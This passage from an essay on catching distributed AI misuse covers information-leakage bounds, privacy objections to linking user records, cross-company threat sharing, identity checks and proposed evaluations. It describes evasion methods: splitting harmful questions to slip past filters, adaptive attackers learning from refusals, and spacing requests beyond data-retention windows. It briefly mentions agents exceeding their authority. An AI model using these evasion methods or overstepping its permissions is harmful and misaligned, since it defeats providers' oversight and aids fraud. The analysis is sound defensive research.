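IIL = p(*a*\* | *h*, *q*) × log [ p(*a*\* | *h*, *q*) / p(*a*\* | *q*) ].

The logarithm measures how much the replies multiplied the attacker's confidence, and the factor in front gives more weight to attackers who end up nearly certain. Suppose one attacker goes from 10% to 90% and another from 0.1% to 0.9%. Both have become nine times more confident, but with natural logarithms the first leak scores 1.98 and the second 0.02. The lower score makes sense because the second attacker still has almost no idea of the answer.

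This measure can detect harm that a filter overlooks, because it doesn't require any single reply to be harmful. In an earlier version of the paper, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) had a small model attack a larger one protected by filters. On biology questions, the small model gained 0.95 on average by splitting each question up, compared with 0.43 using a standard jailbreak. The filters also flagged the split-up questions less often, 0.34 times per attack compared with 1.15 for the jailbreak.

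The proposed guarantee limits expected leakage to *ε* over *k* exchanges, whichever *k* questions the attacker asks. To calculate this for every possible set of questions would be very difficult, so Glukhov and colleagues limit each exchange separately and add up the results:

total leakage ≤ *kε* + *D*.

In this formula, *ε* is the limit on what a single exchange can leak, and *D* measures how much the answers depend on each other, given what the attacker already believed. If *D* is zero, ten answers that each leak at most 0.05 leak at most 0.5 together. The provider doesn't have to know whether the answers went to one account or ten.

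The 2024 version includes a simple defence that meets the limit. For a risky topic, the provider returns the model's real answer with probability *t*, and otherwise returns a useless one, such as a blank. If a single answer could leak at most *L*, the provider sets *t* to *ε*/*L*, or 1 if that is smaller. Suppose *L* is 0.5 and the provider wants to keep the total leaked over ten answers to at most 0.5. It must set *ε* to 0.05 and *t* to 10%, so honest users who ask about the topic get a real answer one time in ten. To protect against 100 questions instead of ten, it can give a real answer only one time in a hundred. The model's usefulness on that topic falls in proportion to *t*.

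A cleverer defence could do better for some users, but not for all. Glukhov and colleagues prove that what an honest user can learn from an answer is at most *ε* plus two amounts: the part of the user's question that the harmful knowledge leaves open, and how much more certain the answer would make an attacker of something harmless. A user whose question has little to do with the harmful one therefore loses little, but a security tester who wants to know exactly what an intruder wants to know can learn hardly more than *ε* allows.

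The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The provider can list the harmful questions and recognise their answers.
- The attacker's starting beliefs belong to a set that the provider has considered. Help from a rival company changes those beliefs, so the set has to include attackers who arrive with half the answer.
- The attacker asks at most *k* questions. A provider that can't link accounts doesn't know how many questions one person has asked.
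- *D* is zero or small. Glukhov and colleagues suggest that this could hold when each question has a single true answer.

The last assumption is doubtful for decomposition attacks. Suppose the code to a safe is the last digit of the sum of two secret random digits. An answer that gives one of the digits leaks nothing about the code, but two answers that give both reveal it completely. All of that leakage is in *D*, and limiting what single answers leak doesn't reduce it. The simple limit *kε* becomes less useful the more an attack depends on combining answers.

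The measure also covers only what a user learns, so it misses the harm done by an agent that sends a fraudulent email without teaching the fraudster anything. The theory is therefore best suited to dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a weapon, and to proving that this kind of safety makes a system less useful. That loss can be too great for an ordinary office assistant, since no provider could run one that returned nine blank replies out of ten.

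### The privacy objection

The alternative is to link the records of many people, most of whom have done nothing wrong. In the earlier example of a million sessions with ten harmful ones, the provider would keep and search 999,990 harmless sessions to find the ten. Users tell AI systems about illnesses, debts, legal trouble and family quarrels, and many would write differently if they expected someone to compare this week's conversation with last year's.

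A provider can't avoid this by keeping only suspicious records. Request A becomes useful evidence only after D arrives, so the provider must have kept A when it looked innocent, along with everyone else's innocent requests. The links will also sometimes be wrong, because people in one household may share a payment card and everyone in an office may share a network address.

Stored records also create dangers unrelated to fraud. Someone can steal them, a court can order the company to hand them over, and a later owner or government can search them for something else. The September 2026 report in which Anthropic describes its misuse investigations also covers surveillance systems that others built to identify and monitor dissidents. Software that can infer a hidden plan from scattered office requests could also infer that somebody is organising a strike.

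This is a serious objection, and it holds even if the false positive rate is low. If a company searches someone's records every day for a year, that person has lost some privacy even if nothing is ever flagged. Providers can reduce the intrusion in several ways, but each makes some attacks easier.

Clio, a system Anthropic built to study how people use Claude, summarises conversations in groups. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how to extract private information from Clio, describes its main stages. A language model extracts the user's request from each conversation, leaving out personal details. Clio clusters similar requests and discards clusters with few users or conversations (for example, fewer than 50 conversations). Another model then checks each cluster's summary for personal information and scores it from 1 to 5.

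Clio could help an analyst notice that hundreds of accounts are running the same romance scam. It would almost certainly miss the invoice fraud, because five requests fall below the minimum cluster size that protects individuals' privacy, and the template request would disappear among thousands of honest ones. If an analyst finds a worrying cluster, someone still has to open the original conversations before the company can act against an account. *Clio* (2024) acknowledges that personal details could slip through several stages if the stages fail in the same way, and that a summary can expose a community without naming anybody, so Anthropic audits the system regularly.

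A shorter retention period reduces what a thief or a court can obtain, but it also makes it easier for a patient attacker to space requests so that the provider never holds two at once. If the provider deletes everything after 30 days, a fraudster can do this by leaving 31 days between requests, and all five take 124 days. With 90-day retention, the same fraud takes about a year. Many fraudsters wouldn't wait that long, but a state-backed group might. The provider could delete the text and keep a much smaller record, such as the few bits per session that Isak and Dressman store under a single user ID, but a reviewer could then no longer check whether a flag was fair.

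The provider could also agree to search linked records only after some independent event, such as a victim's complaint, a stolen payment card or a serious flag in one session. Staff would then leave nearly all honest users' histories unread, though the company would still store them. This rule suits investigations well, since Khilar's simulations recovered almost a whole campaign from the 30% of accounts that other evidence had already exposed. But the provider gives up early detection. In the invoice fraud, the first such event would probably be the victim's complaint, after the money had gone. Giving up early detection for the sake of privacy is reasonable for ordinary fraud, but much harder to accept for biological weapons.

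Some business customers have contracts for zero data retention, under which the provider doesn't store their prompts and replies after answering. A monitor can still check such a session while it runs, but can't compare its text with earlier sessions. Some comparison may still be possible if the contract lets the provider keep safety scores or flagged material, but these terms vary between companies and products. A provider that claims to catch 80% of distributed attacks should state whether the claim covers these customers.

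### Sharing between companies

AI companies already share some information about threats under a voluntary agreement that the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as participants. The companies may share information about weaknesses in models, threats to models (including details of possible attackers) and dangerous capabilities. Recipients may use it only for safety and security, which includes improving systems that detect misuse.

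The Forum deliberately keeps the scope narrow, seeking information that specialists can act on and concentrating on the most serious risks, such as weapons of mass destruction and advanced cyberattacks. An invoice fraud would fall outside that scope. Competitors who exchange information must also comply with antitrust law, and the Forum warns that companies will share less if sharing exposes them to liability or triggers a duty to report to a regulator.

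The results so far are hard to judge. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update from February 2026, reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. In May the Forum said that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but it gave no figures for attacks stopped or accounts found. Anthropic reports sharing intelligence from its cases with authorities and industry partners where appropriate, but it does not measure what the recipients did with it.

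US government programmes have mostly had other aims. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reported in February that a federal centre for sharing information about AI-related cyber threats was still in development. *AI Integrity* (2026) objects that the plan covers critical industries that use AI but not the companies that develop the most advanced models, and recommends adding them. A separate group, announced in July, does include developers. Its members will share software vulnerabilities that AI systems discover, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). That could help a hospital repair its network, but it wouldn't help two AI companies notice that they have the same fraudulent customer.

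Sharing works best after one company has caught someone. If the first company bans the fraudster, it could send the second a scrambled version of the payment card number, and the second could look for a match without learning about anyone else's card. In the example, though, neither company has a reason to send a warning, because each has seen only two harmless requests.

To detect the fraud jointly, the companies would have to pool records of people none of them suspects, which makes the privacy objection much stronger. Even the pooled records might not be enough. Sun and colleagues tested a monitor that had exact information about what each request provided and combined the requests of all users. To stop every attack, it had to refuse about 22% of comparable honest requests. A defender who knew where each answer ended up could have stopped every attack without refusing anyone else. Companies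 would therefore gain more by sharing reliable evidence of who controls an account than by sharing conversations.

### Restricting access instead of judging behaviour

A provider can also decide in advance who may use an ability, or make new accounts expensive. Sun and colleagues list identity and payment checks, rate limits and restricted tools among the ways around their result, since each gives the provider information that the requests don't contain or puts an obstacle in the user's way.

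The cost of a new identity matters because attackers learn from refusals. In one experiment, an attacker who adjusted its approach based only on whether each request got through succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for an attacker with a fixed approach. If every new attempt requires a new verified identity, experimenting becomes expensive. As an invented example, suppose a fraudster needs 20 accounts to steal $5,000. The fraud is profitable if each false identity costs $50 ($1,000 in total), but not if each costs $300 ($6,000 in total). A government that wants to spy on its rivals would pay either price.

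Identity checks burden honest people too. Some lack the right documents, and others, such as dissidents and journalists' sources, have good reasons not to show them. The provider also holds more personal data as a result. A privacy-preserving credential could reduce the conflict with privacy by proving that a user hasn't already opened an account, without revealing who the user is, but somebody trustworthy would have to issue it.

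Vetting customers in advance, as a provider might do with security testers, suits abilities that few people need and that can do great damage. It isn't practical for ordinary tasks, such as writing a polite letter about a change of bank, because too many people need them.

There is little evidence that vetting reduces misuse. Anthropic reports that the cases it caught up to August 2026 involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, except for one case of illicit copying that involved its Fable and Mythos-class models. Tighter access or better safeguards could explain this, but so could the fact that the newer models had been available for less time.

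Another proposal is to ask for permission again when a task changes character. *When One Task Becomes Another* (Soto, 2026) proposes a system outside the agent that decides, at each important change, whether a new action is allowed. The paper is concerned with agents that exceed their authority while pursuing a legitimate goal, not with misuse by users. Commercial products have begun to work in a similar way. *1Password limits AI agent access with task-based verification* (Anthony, 2026) describes a system that checks each task, grants permissions only when the agent needs them and keeps passwords outside the model. Common standards are less advanced. *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that the group responsible for OAuth, the standard that lets one application act on a user's account in another without the password, is still discussing how to handle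 agents.

These controls protect the organisation that deploys the agent. If a dishonest employee asks the company's own agent to pay a false invoice, the agent may lack permission, or the request may go to a manager. But the invoice fraudster runs the agent, decides which tools it has, and approves any request for fresh approval. With an open-weight model, the fraudster can also remove the approval step.

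The fraudster's agent is still limited by systems and people it doesn't control. It can't approve a payment in the victim's accounts system or stop the victim from phoning the real supplier on a number the victim already has. The receiving bank may be able to see that the name on the account doesn't match the supplier's. Either the phone call or the name check would expose this fraud without anyone reading an AI conversation. Suppliers of dangerous biological materials can also check their customers, but someone who uses AI to write propaganda needs nobody's approval.

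### Measurements that would decide it

For each serious kind of harm, evaluators should first measure how much a monitored model adds to what an attacker can do with the best open-weight models. The uplift measure of Brown and colleagues would work if a strong open-weight model replaced their weak one. If the uplift is close to zero, no AI company can see enough through monitoring, and effort should go into protecting the victims. If it is large, the attacker still has to send important pieces of the task to a company that could detect them. Evaluators would have to repeat the test whenever a strong new open-weight model was released.

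AI companies could also estimate how often attackers use more than one of them by comparing lists of the campaigns they detect. Suppose two companies detect 100 and 80 of the campaigns active at both, and 20 campaigns are on both lists. If they detect campaigns independently, the total is about 100 × 80 / 20 = 400. Together they have found 160, so both have missed about 240. The true number is probably higher, because careless attackers are easy for both companies to catch, which makes the overlap larger than it would be if detection were independent. The companies would have to compare their lists before exchanging warnings, since warnings would increase the overlap further.

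Independent testers could stage attacks across several companies' models and open-weight models, first with the companies sharing nothing and then with them sharing account identifiers. The testers should count how many attacks the companies stop in time, how many honest accounts they wrongly link, and how many people's records they search for each attack they find. If sharing identifiers raised detection from 20% to 60% while wrongly linking very few honest accounts, the case for sharing them would be strong. If detection barely rose until the companies pooled whole conversations, they would be asking millions of honest users to give up a lot of privacy for a method that attackers could avoid by downloading an open-weight model.
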